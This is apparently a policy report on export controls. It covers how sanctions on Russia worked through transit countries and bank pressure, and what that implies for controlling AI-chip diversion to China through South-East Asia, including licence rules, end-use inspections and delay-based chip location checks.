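Bank of Finland researchers compared the prices exporters charged Russia with those they charged other customers. Chinese prices for controlled goods rose 87 percent for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, and 9 percent for buyers elsewhere, according to The Moscow Times (2025). The value of Chinese ball bearings sold to Russia rose 76 percent while the quantity fell 13 percent, so each bearing cost about twice as much. Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* reports that, across 14 exporting countries, prices of controlled goods rose 75 percent while those of other goods hardly changed.

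Risinger and Hilgenstock calculate that in 2025 Russia paid about four times as much as China's other customers for high-priority goods. Russia was already paying more in 2021, perhaps because it bought better versions or smaller quantities, so the gap did not all arise during the war. Across all its suppliers, Russia paid less than 50 percent above world prices for most of the war. Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that such results depend heavily on how one handles outliers and mixed units, and they make no claim about causes.

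Emlinger and Lefebvre examined why Russia's imports of high-priority goods became 122 percent more expensive. Freight and insurance explain part of the rise, and they attribute most of the remainder to sellers raising their margins once Western competitors had left. Russia had not switched to more expensive countries, since before the war the coalition's products cost 78 percent more on average than equivalents from elsewhere. The replacements may also be of lower quality. Simola (2026), in *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia*, cites surveys in which Russian companies often rated them, particularly the Chinese ones, as worse.

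Higher prices drain the buyer's budget, but they also make supplying the goods more profitable, which helps to explain why so many Turkish firms entered the market.

### What pressure did in particular countries

Turkey provides the clearest sequence. Its exports of high-priority goods to Russia rose from about $3 million a month before the war to $38 million in December 2022. In March 2023, after giving the European Commission verbal assurances, the government told companies to stop moving sanctioned foreign goods through Turkey to Russia, according to Geopolitical Futures' *Daily Memo*. Shortly before the American threat to banks in December 2023, the monthly figure was still $26.5 million. By July 2024 it had fallen to $4.5 million, as Militarnyi's *Turkey Restricts Export of Key Military-Related Products to Russia* reports, and Turkish banks had begun refusing the payments. The figure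 for August was $4.1 million, according to The Moscow Times (2024), which also describes a block in Turkey's electronic customs system on high-priority goods of American origin.

Exports fell by about 30 percent from their peak over a year that included the verbal assurances, and by 83 percent in the seven months after the threat. Figures for single months are noisy, and the customs block may account for part of the later fall, but the bank explanation fits other evidence. Chupilkin and colleagues found less rerouting in products whose traders normally depend on bank finance, and Indian exports of listed electronics also collapsed after the Treasury warned Indian banks in 2024.

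Some of the Turkish trade has shifted to other routes, and traders now seem to send some of the goods through Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan, which the Turkish restrictions do not cover. bne IntelliNews reported that in 2023 Turkey was already recording rapidly growing exports of high-priority goods to five former Soviet states whose own statistics showed no matching imports.

Elsewhere the evidence is thinner, partly because some governments stopped reporting their trade or never reported it in enough detail.

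| Country | High-priority exports to Russia | Pressure or policy change | Problem with the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | $38m in December 2022, $4.1m in August 2024 | Transit stop, threat to banks, customs block | Some trade moved to neighbours |
| Malaysia | $20m in August 2024, under $1m in most months of 2025 (bearings, optics and similar parts only) | No specific cause established | Incomplete reporting |
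| Kazakhstan | Large rise after 2022 | Visits by the EU envoy, American warnings | No monthly data after February 2024 |
| Thailand | $32m in February 2025, its highest month | No specific cause established | No data after that month |
| UAE | About 5% of Russia's high-priority imports in 2023 | Visits by the EU envoy, threat to banks | Publishes no product-level data |

O'Sullivan praised Kazakhstan in June 2024 for a progressive decline in re-exports, according to The Astana Times' *EU Sanctions Envoy Hails Kazakhstan’s Efforts in Reducing Re-exports to Russia*. Outsiders cannot check this against Kazakh figures, because their publication had stopped four months earlier. In May 2025 EU officials counted Armenia, India, Serbia and Uzbekistan as partial successes but still listed Kazakhstan, Turkey and the UAE as problems, according to Kun.uz's *EU reports success in blocking military-use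 exports to Russia via Uzbekistan* (2025). This less favourable assessment is probably more reliable, since an envoy has good reason to praise his hosts in public.

*A game of cat and mouse*, from the Polish research centre OSW, concludes that governments outside the coalition typically acted only when coalition members pressed them. Hilgenstock ranks the threat to banks among the most effective measures of the war, and says that Washington did not have to carry it out in almost two years. That slightly overstates the case, because several Kyrgyz banks came under Western sanctions in 2025. Risinger and Hilgenstock also find that the prices China charged did not jump immediately after the order. A jump would be expected if Chinese sellers had suddenly faced much greater risk.

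The threat has not been credible against China's largest banks, because punishing them would disrupt payments for a large part of world trade, including that of American companies. Edward Fishman, a former US Treasury official, asked in Deccan Herald, "Do you really want to strain your relationship with the UAE or China?" The threat is also imprecise, since a bank that fears punishment may find it cheaper to drop a whole market than to inspect invoices. Turkey's total exports to Russia, most of them lawful, fell by a third in the first quarter of 2024, according to Air Freight News.

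### How far this applies to AI chips

AI chips are in several ways easier to control than the chips Russia obtains. The semiconductor industry shipped more than 3 trillion chips between 2021 and 2023, according to *The Critical Effort to Combat Illicit Chip Diversion*, a paper from SIA, the American chipmakers' association. At that rate, the industry ships about 466,000 chips every 15 seconds, which is Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of AI processors smuggled to China. Many of the chips in Russian missiles are old, cheap models that have sat in warehouses for years. Nvidia alone designs its leading processors, one manufacturer makes most of them, and they are new enough for sales records to be useful.

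Most of the gap in Russia's supplies closed because China, a large industrial country outside the coalition, sold it Chinese-made products. China can make AI chips itself, but no third country offers it a ready substitute for Nvidia's. Transit routes, which played a fairly small part in supplying Russia, therefore matter more for China's supply of AI chips, and closing one would do more damage to the buyer.

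Higher prices should also deter buyers of AI chips more than they deter Russia's weapons makers. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and contains $2,000 worth of foreign chips. If the price of the chips quadruples, the missile costs only 0.6 percent more, which is too little to stop the military from buying it. The processors for a cluster of 10,000 H100s cost $250 million at $25,000 each, so doubling their price adds $250 million. A commercial buyer might then settle for Chinese chips or rent computing power abroad. The Russian studies can't be used to predict the effect of renting, because goods such as ball bearings can't be used remotely.

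Malaysia and Singapore have more opportunity than Kazakhstan to stop diverted goods at the border. Kazakhstan and Russia belong to the same customs union, so goods can move from one to the other with few checks. A server leaving Kuala Lumpur for Shenzhen has to be declared for export and go through an airport, where officers could stop it.

Diverted AI chips are harder to detect in other respects. Ukrainian investigators can recover a chip from a missile's wreckage, read its markings and ask the maker who bought it, but a diverted AI chip sits in a guarded data centre where investigators cannot easily examine it. The short list of customs codes used for Russia would also work less well for AI chips. If banks in Malaysia screened payments by the customs heading for AI servers, they would hold up ordinary laptop sales too, so they would need model numbers or a more specific national code.

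The threat to banks would also be far harder to use against trade with China. Adeyemo argued to foreign banks that their Russian business was small compared with their need for dollars. Banks in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur do substantial business with China, and their governments would resist a threat vague enough to make them abandon Chinese customers. A threat limited to payments for named server models without an export permit would be more defensible. It would probably deter fewer people than the order on Russia did, because that order worked partly by making banks avoid anything doubtful.

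The controls on Russia differ most from those on AI chips for China in their purpose. The coalition's members were responding to an invasion, and their envoys could show a Kazakh or Turkish minister photographs of Western parts from missiles that had hit Ukrainian cities. The envoys were also asking transit countries to refuse sales that coalition members had stopped making themselves. There is much less agreement on how dangerous China's AI industry is, and the United States still licenses some H200 sales to it.

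## Bringing transit countries in: access, licences and penalties

A transit country that polices diversion pays for the customs officers, upsets some of its traders and perhaps the Chinese government, and gains little security of its own. Its losses depend on what the US government wants it to stop. If Malaysian officers intercepted 10,000 smuggled H100s a year, at $25,000 each, the chips would be worth $250 million, but most of that money goes to Nvidia and the server makers. If local traders keep 5 percent, Malaysia would lose $12.5 million of business a year.

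Ending rentals to Chinese companies would cost far more, since people in the industry think the Chinese market accounts for about half of Malaysia's data-centre capacity. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia approved 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, or 35 percent of all the investment it approved.

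Washington can try to change this calculation by offering better access to chips, requiring licences for a whole country, writing export control promises into trade deals, blacklisting particular firms, or helping with customs work. It has tried all of these since 2025, often without deciding how to combine them.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the most systematic attempt. It sorted the world into three groups, which most people called tiers:

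- The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Britain, could buy AI chips with few limits.
- China, Russia and about 20 other countries under an American arms embargo remained closed to exports.
- Every other country faced caps. This middle tier included Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and the Gulf states, and also 17 of the 27 EU members.

The cap for ordinary buyers in each middle-tier country was about 50,000 H100s in total from 2025 to 2027. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 H100s a year per buyer did not count towards it. A government could double its country's cap to about 100,000 by signing an arrangement with Washington on export controls and technology security.

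Companies could also get more chips by applying for approval themselves. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) distinguishes "universal" approval, for companies based in the United States or the 18 allies, from "national" approval, for most others. A company with national approval could have up to about 320,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2027. A company with universal approval could put no more than 7 percent of its AI computing power in any middle-tier country.

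Even in the top tier, some buyers had to certify that they would not transfer the chips outside the tier, including by renting them out over the internet, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. For shipments above about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certificate before the chips left.

The scheme's one real strength as an offer to transit countries was that a government knew what it had to sign and how many more chips it would get. But the ordinary cap of 50,000 H100s was small for a country with Malaysia's plans. Running that many chips takes roughly 70 megawatts with cooling, and Malaysia already has about 1,400 megawatts of data centres. Many of those data centres do not do AI work, however, and American cloud companies would have had their own allowance.

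Most of the objections came from allied governments and US companies. The European Commission complained that the tiers split the EU's single market, and Poland resented being ranked below Germany. Nvidia called the rule overreach, and Microsoft warned that middle-tier countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it said would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

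BIS did not formally remove the rule until November 2026, and in the meantime companies were unsure which parts still applied, according to Morrison Foerster. Since no exporter had to comply with the caps, nobody knows whether governments would have signed up for the larger ones.

### What the Gulf states got for their promises

The Trump administration replaced the worldwide scheme with individual deals. President Trump visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in the same week that his administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, and the rest to American companies building data centres there. G42 would receive 300,000 chips over three years, close to the most that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed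 an approved company.

The UAE promised to guard against diversion and agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home. Deliveries were slow because American officials held back licences while they negotiated over the investments. The Commerce Department waited until November 2025 to authorise G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors, subject to security and reporting conditions.

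There is some evidence that access changed behaviour. G42 had close ties to China, and American officials spent much of 2023 pressing it to choose between China and the United States. G42 removed Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese investments in order to get chips. This was a bigger concession than any American official has obtained from a company in Malaysia or Singapore. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an agreement backed by the American and Emirati governments.

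The agreements appear to stand. The UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026, and the rule BIS issued that month added no Gulf state to its list of high-risk countries. But the chips still ship under individual licences, so Washington can slow the deals without cancelling them.

The Gulf model would be hard to copy in South-East Asia. Abu Dhabi could offer tens of billions of dollars of investment and had few Chinese tenants to lose. The model also favours countries with money to invest in the United States, which are not necessarily the ones smugglers use most.

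### Promises in trade deals

Trade negotiators could offer a different inducement, tariff relief. On 26 October 2025 Malaysia signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with the United States that committed it to align with American export controls and to stop its companies from supplying items those controls had blocked. Cambodia signed a similar agreement the same day, and Indonesia signed its own on 19 February 2026.

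As written, this clause was much broader than Malaysia's chip permit, because it covered American controls in general. Malaysian ministers told critics at home that they kept discretion over how to apply it. China's commerce ministry said it had grave concerns about the deal.

The day after Indonesia signed, the US Supreme Court ruled that the president could not use emergency powers to impose tariffs, which removed most of the threat that had led these governments to negotiate. In March, Malaysia's trade minister reportedly called his country's agreement null and void, and its legal status is unclear. Indonesia's agreement still needed ratification when the court ruled. Coalition planners should not count on either clause as a working obligation.

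The tariff cases show the weakness of exchanging changes in export controls for something unrelated to chips. When the tariff threat against Malaysia weakened, so did its reason to keep its promise to change its controls. The EU's non-binding joint statement with the United States in August 2025 linked the two sides' promises better, because both concerned AI chips. The EU planned to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, and the United States would try to ease chip exports to the EU once those requirements were in place.

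The promises did not protect the countries that made them, either. In November 2026 BIS put new licence requirements on both Malaysia and Indonesia.

### The November 2026 rule, step by step

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 15 November. It took effect four days later, with public comments open until 19 January 2027. BIS described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

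An exporter with a shipment of advanced chips now has to work through several points.

1. **The destination.** Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, because BIS considers that these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The rule also restores a licence requirement for older groups of countries, which included Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the UAE when BIS first applied it to them in 2023.
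2. **The buyer's headquarters.** In the five newly named countries, no country licence is necessary if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, provided that the exporter reports the sale.
3. **The data centre's customers.** Anywhere in the world, the exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS will decide these applications case by case.
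4. **Later changes.** A data centre that starts serving such customers after it has received the chips may need a licence at that point, even if its owner had nothing to do with the original sale.

The data-centre control has an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks videos on a social media app. An operator would find it hard to check that a customer was keeping to this exception, since ByteDance could switch the same processors from recommending videos to training a language model within a day.

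Some examples show how the two licence requirements combine. In these examples, the buyers are not Chinese-owned and the customers are not running recommender systems.

| Buyer | Use of the chips | Country licence | Data-centre licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company in Malaysia | Serves European customers | No, if the exporter reports the sale | No |
| American company in Malaysia | Rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI company | No, if the exporter reports the sale | Yes |
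| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Serves Malaysian banks | Yes | No |
| Japanese company in Japan | Rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI company | No | Yes |
| Japanese company in Japan | Rents 500 H100s to a Chinese AI company | No | No |

Under the rule, the Commerce Department will also watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements, a lower status in the American export control system, or Entity List designations for the people involved. Its summary does not define toleration, and Malaysia and Singapore could reasonably ask whether a slow investigation would count.

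Chip designers in South-East Asia face a further burden. According to Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, manufacturers such as TSMC and Samsung now need a licence to make chips designed in the four South-East Asian countries as well as those designed in China.

### What 12,000,000 means

The data-centre control applies above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure that BIS also uses in its limit on chip sales to China. For a single chip, the exact formula is

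TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second) × (length in bits of the numbers).

The factor of 2 reflects that multiplying and adding count as two operations. Manufacturers' advertised chip speeds already include this factor, so in practice one can multiply the advertised speed by the number of bits. Advertised speeds that assume many of the numbers are zero cannot be used.

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 989 × 16 = 15,824. On 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast, but each number is half as long, so the result is about the same. If a chip's results differ by bit length, BIS uses the highest.

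An operator crosses the 12,000,000 TPP threshold with its 759th H100, at 15,824 TPP per chip. That many H100s cost about $19 million at $25,000 each and fill 95 eight-chip servers, which draw about one megawatt before cooling. With the newer B200, at roughly 36,000 TPP each, an operator reaches the threshold with about 330 chips. Garcia Herrero's description of the threshold as low enough to cover almost any AI data centre is therefore fair, but only for centres with Chinese customers.

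Operators have to add up the computing power they provide at one site or across "linked" sites, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. For example, a company that rents 700 H100s at a site in Johor to Chinese customers would provide about 11.1 million TPP and need no data-centre licence. If it linked that site to another where it rents them 100 more, the total would rise to about 12.7 million, so it would need a licence.

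A Chinese company could get around the threshold by renting 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected data centres, for a total of 7,000. This would suit work that splits easily, such as answering users' questions with a finished model, but would be much less suitable for training a large model, because the processors have to exchange data constantly.

### Ninety days for existing services

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies before the rule came out have 90 days, from 19 November 2026 to 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. As the rule is worded, applying by the deadline is not enough, so operators depend on how quickly BIS decides.

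An operator that carries on without a licence will "face future export restrictions". Although BIS cannot switch off servers in Johor, it can stop the operator from buying more chips, which is a severe penalty for a company that plans to expand. A company that already has all the chips it wants might keep its Chinese tenants, although its processors will be out of date within a few years.

The rule treats cargo in transit separately. Some shipments that were already on their way have 30 days to arrive under the old conditions.

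### Halted servers and stalled loans

The *Financial Times* reported on 26 November that Nvidia had told companies that build servers with its processors to stop shipping them to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Super Micro told their buyers about the halt, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), and it was unclear whether it was temporary. If the halt covers American cloud companies in those countries, it goes further than the rule requires. One executive told the newspaper there was no guidance on how to apply for a licence, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026).

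Banks reacted at least as strongly. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, summarises a Bloomberg report on four loans worth $7.8 billion that were facing delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. None had been cancelled. A Chinese financial site gives the individual amounts in CFi.CN's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026):

- $6.6 billion for Bridge Data Centres, owned by the American investment firm Bain Capital, where lenders postponed their checks
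- $480 million for Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company, whose banks had more questions
- $372 million for Digital Halo, which lost one bank
- $300 million for a Thai data centre, which lost a credit fund

Bridge accounts for about 85 percent of that total. Garcia Herrero names it as one of the two largest China-linked operators in the region, with ByteDance as its main link to China, so trouble for Bridge is presumably close to what the rule's writers wanted. Citigroup and JPMorgan had already added terms to Bridge's loan covering American chip exports, according to *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026).

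The Indonesian company Zankore is harder to see as an intended target, because Nvidia is developing the project with Nokia and the telecoms operator Indosat. Zankore signed a loan of up to $3.1 billion in September. Its lenders now want to know whether the chips can lawfully go to Indonesia, and what happens if Washington delays, refuses or withdraws a licence. They have stopped selling shares of the loan to other banks, and Zankore has not drawn any of the money, according to The Business Times' *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026). A lawyer in Singapore expects lenders to demand an American licence before they release money for chips.

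In Malaysia, a property consultant told Mustaffa that capital "has not fled the market, but has become more selective". An anonymous former project manager thought up to half of the capacity under contract in South-East Asia might never be built. He said some operators had reserved far more electricity than they were sure of using, half of it for Chinese clients, so some of that capacity was speculative in any case.

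The rule did not cause all of this. Bankers told Teoh about halted Malaysian deals on 13 November, two days before BIS announced the rule, though by then they were expecting something like it. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) describes an industry that already faced questions about its financing and returns. Separating the projects that the rule stopped from those that were already weak will take until well after the February deadline.

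### Blacklisting firms and training officers

Blacklisting a company does not place the same restrictions on other companies in its country. On 24 November the United States added Megaspeed and six related entities in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to its trade blacklist. The Malaysian trade ministry then had the country's investment agency tell data-centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, reported that this advice was being prepared on the same day as the listing.

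The response is striking given that no Malaysian law makes an American listing binding. Malaysia gave up little by responding this way, since the ministry could present the problem as misconduct by seven companies. But listings come late, because American officials need evidence against a named firm, and the chips may be gone by the time they have it.

Help with customs work suits governments that are willing to act but lack the means. The State Department's Export Control and Related Border Security programme, which has run for more than two decades, trains customs and licensing officers, supplies inspection equipment and helps governments draft laws. Japan holds an annual seminar on export controls for Asian officials. Both grew out of concern about weapons of mass destruction, and an officer trained to recognise centrifuge parts may not be able to tell an H100 board from a cheap graphics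 card.

Hiring and training more officers costs little compared with everything else in this field. Fifty additional Malaysian officers at $30,000 a year each would cost $1.5 million a year, about a ninth of the value of the servers that Malaysian customs seized in one operation in June 2026. The officers would need model numbers, a contact at Nvidia who can look up a serial number, and someone to compare import and export declarations. Good evidence on the results of training is scarce, because it is far easier to count the officers trained than the extra shipments they catch as a result.

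### Whether to press whole countries

The best case for country-wide pressure begins with how much computing power China gets through South-East Asia. Garcia Herrero cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that computing power rented abroad makes up 23 percent of China's total in 2026. About two-thirds of China's overseas rental demand goes to South-East Asia, so the region may supply around 15 percent of the computing power that Chinese companies use. She estimates that 32 percent of live data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China, or 63 percent if every unknown tenant is Chinese.

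These figures support the worldwide data-centre control much better than the country licences. Under the worldwide control, a Japanese company that rents 1,000 H100s to ByteDance needs permission just as a Malaysian one does, so the rule singles out neither government. The case for the country licences has to rest on how much they further reduce smuggling.

Country-wide licence requirements give American officials a record of imports that Malaysia does not keep, because each application names the buyer before the chips leave. Covering four neighbouring countries at once also makes it harder for a smuggler to move from Johor to Batam or Bangkok. The requirements also involve governments, which, unlike blacklisted companies, can change their countries' laws and inspect their airports.

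Pressure has also led governments to act. In early July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Washington was drafting chip restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand, and ten days later Malaysia introduced its permit. In November 2026, two days after BIS filed the new American rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that data-centre operators should comply with it, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The first case is more useful, because Malaysia acted while it could still hope to avoid the restrictions. Once a government is on the list, it will do more only if it expects that to get it removed.

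BIS has given little reason to expect that, since its summary of the rule describes a procedure for adding countries but none for removing them. BIS named Singapore as a diversion risk on 15 November, even though Singapore was a founding member of Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration that same day. Singapore's government replied that the country was a "trusted international business hub" and that it was discussing the details with American officials (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Indonesia said that it was reviewing the effects (CNA, 2026, *US AI chip export curbs*).

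The treatment of Singapore is defensible, because a country can join a group without enforcing controls, and Singapore still does not make it an offence to send most of these chips to China. An automatic exemption for Pax Silica members would have rewarded countries just for signing. But Thailand and Malaysia, which have signed neither declaration, received the same treatment as Singapore, so their ministers have no reason to think that joining would help them.

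The exclusion for American companies adds to the resentment and may also be bad policy. A Malaysian company that serves local hospitals needs a licence that an American competitor in Malaysia does not. BIS can punish American companies more easily, which is a sensible reason to trust them more with hardware. But to a Malaysian minister, the rule can easily look like industrial policy for American cloud companies, especially since BIS has been willing since January to consider applications to sell H200s to China itself.

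The worldwide control on data centres seems worth keeping, with clearer guidance and perhaps a higher threshold. The country licences are defensible only as a temporary measure with published conditions for ending them. For example, BIS could exempt locally owned companies in any country that puts AI chips on its own control list, records who imports them, and answers requests for shipping records within 30 days. Malaysia would need to start recording imports, and some help with customs staff would then be more useful than it is now.

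Even that offer would depend on whether transit countries believe the policy will last. Garcia Herrero expects much to depend on talks between the United States and China before their trade truce ends on 10 January 2027. A government that passes an unpopular law to satisfy the November rule could find a few weeks later that the United States had given up the rule in exchange for rare earths.

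## Checking where chips are after the sale

A licence records where a buyer promised to keep its chips. Officials can check that promise by visiting the building, which requires the host government's permission and the owner's cooperation. They can also have a trusted server exchange messages with the chip and use the delay to calculate how far away it can be. This method doesn't require access to the building, but it works well only from a server fairly near the chip, often in the same country. If a chip stops responding, someone in the host country still has to check in person.

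### How an end-use check works

BIS carries out pre-licence checks and post-shipment verifications, which the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General calls end-use checks. In a pre-licence check, an officer finds out whether the buyer is a real business with a plausible need for the goods. In a post-shipment verification, an officer goes to see whether the goods are where they should be.

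BIS chooses a transaction, and an export control officer at a nearby American embassy asks the foreign company for a visit. Some host governments, including China's, insist on arranging the visits themselves. The visit also requires the company's consent. BIS cannot compel the government or the company, but it can punish delay. Under a policy from October 2022, it allows about 60 days for a check before putting the company on its Unverified List, which makes American goods harder for the company to buy. After another 60 days, the company can end up on the Entity List. BIS added 63 parties to the Unverified List in 2023, including 31 in China that had not scheduled checks in time, according to Kurland (2024), then a senior enforcement official.

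*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a good inspection of a data centre. Before the visit, the company sends its licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and its delivery records. The inspector then compares a random sample of chips with the list, photographs them and reports any discrepancy.

An inspector can expose a large diversion by checking a fairly small sample. If a company has sold off 10 percent of its chips, the chance that 20 chips picked at random by serial number are all still there is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 percent, so the inspector has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1 percent of the chips are missing, that chance falls to 18 percent, and the inspector would need to check about 300 chips to raise it to 95 percent.

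An inspection only works if the inspector has a reliable list of the chips that should be at the site. BIS's records show how many chips a company has received over the years, not how many should be at a site today. American record-keeping rules do not generally require inventory logs, although data centres approved under one special BIS programme must keep them and report twice a year. Inspections can also fail when the list is good. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors alleged that three men linked to Super Micro had deceived inspectors.

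Avellar and Grunewald also suggest an alternative to site visits, in which BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to the nearest American embassy or consulate. A company whose chips were in Shenzhen would struggle to meet the deadline. Removing a few chips should not disrupt an honest data centre much, because operators already swap out faulty ones. The embassies would need secure storage and trained staff, so Avellar and Grunewald propose starting in a few places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

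### Too few officers

BIS officers carried out more than 1,400 end-use checks in 60 countries in the 2024 fiscal year, according to the findings of a bill reproduced on congress.wiki. These checks covered all kinds of controlled goods, not just chips. The bill counted 11 export control officers abroad in 2025, or about one for every 127 of the 2024 checks. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* noted that a single officer covered all of South-East Asia.

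The number of BIS officers abroad may have more than doubled since. Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, put it at 25 in July 2026 in *FY27 BIS Budget* and asked Congress for 65. The Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove had still put it at 11 in February, so the higher figure may include funded posts that BIS had not yet filled.

| | 2026 fiscal year | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---:|---:|
| BIS budget | $235 million | $450 million |
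| Enforcement unit's budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement unit's positions | 299 | 669 |
| Officials stationed abroad | 25 | 65 |

Sixty-five officers working at the 2024 pace would make about 8,300 checks a year. That would be a big improvement, but at $25,000 per chip, the $3.6 billion of graphics processors that Taiwan sent to Malaysia in early 2025 would fill about 18,000 eight-chip servers. Epoch AI's estimates imply a worldwide stock equivalent to about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025, or 2.75 million such servers. If BIS had used all 1,400 of its checks on AI hardware and seen 100 servers each time, it would have covered about 5 percent of the worldwide total.

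It is hard to say how many officers would be enough. GAO found that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had no long-term workforce plan and decided its staffing needs one budget at a time. More officers abroad would also create more work at home, where each agent was already handling an average of 26 cases and 19 leads, according to BIS's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025).

### Using delay to limit distance

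Each advanced AI chip contains a unique secret key that it can use to prove its identity. Location verification combines that key with a stopwatch:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. And because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance:

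maximum distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2.

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and the message has to go out and come back. A chip that answers a landmark server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is therefore at most 300 × 5 ÷ 2 = 750 km away. Hainan, the Chinese province nearest to Singapore, is almost 2,000 km away, so the chip is not in mainland China, however good its internet connection. Any reply within about 13 milliseconds would rule China out.

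A slow reply is much less informative, because the chip may be far away or it may be in Johor behind a congested network. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, and *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) cites research finding that the local networks at the ends of a connection add around 5 milliseconds. The last column of the table allows for both the fibre speed and the added delay, and assumes a perfectly straight cable.

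| Chip's location | Distance from Singapore | Fastest possible reply | More realistic reply |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Johor Bahru | 20 km | 0.1 ms | 5 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur | 320 km | 2 ms | 8 ms |
| Bangkok | 1,430 km | 10 ms | 19 ms |
| Southern Hainan | 1,970 km | 13 ms | 25 ms |
| Hong Kong | 2,590 km | 17 ms | 31 ms |

One landmark in Singapore could thus rule out China as the location of most chips in Johor and Kuala Lumpur, but replies from chips that really are in Bangkok would usually arrive too late, so Thailand would need its own landmark. Checking chips in northern Vietnam is even harder because Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. A landmark there could rule China out only if the reply came within 0.9 milliseconds, which ordinary networks rarely allow.

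### Objections to location checks

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls the method's precision relatively low. Combining several landmarks helps. In a test described in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), the timings ruled out 9 of 11 false data-centre locations and accepted the true one. That is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from most of China, but not to show which building in Johor holds a chip. False alarms may be a bigger problem. If maintenance or network faults caused half a percent of 100,000 legitimately held chips to miss a weekly check, someone would have to investigate 500 chips every week.

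The method also doesn't work while chips are in a crate, so smugglers who move servers on before anyone installs them will never trigger a suspicious reply. A rule that every chip must check in within, say, 60 days of delivery would at least show which chips had not done so, although by then the servers could be in Shenzhen.

An owner can tamper with the check by delaying a chip's reply, but that only makes the chip look further away. Making a distant chip look close is harder, though Avellar and Grunewald warn that unusually fast private connections or landmarks taken over by an attacker could make it possible. Fast connections matter mainly when a system assumes ordinary internet speeds to narrow the area where the chip could be, since no connection can be faster than light. The risk of compromised landmarks is a reason to use several with different operators.

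**Privacy and security.** Data-centre owners worry that the software could expose their work or give hackers a way in, and that tracking could lead to a remote off switch. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, which the company denied. The basic exchange needs only a random number and a signature, so it reveals nothing about what the chip is computing and doesn't require the ability to stop the chip. But Nvidia's own tool also uses data from the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), so buyers have reason to ask what else it collects and who can see it.

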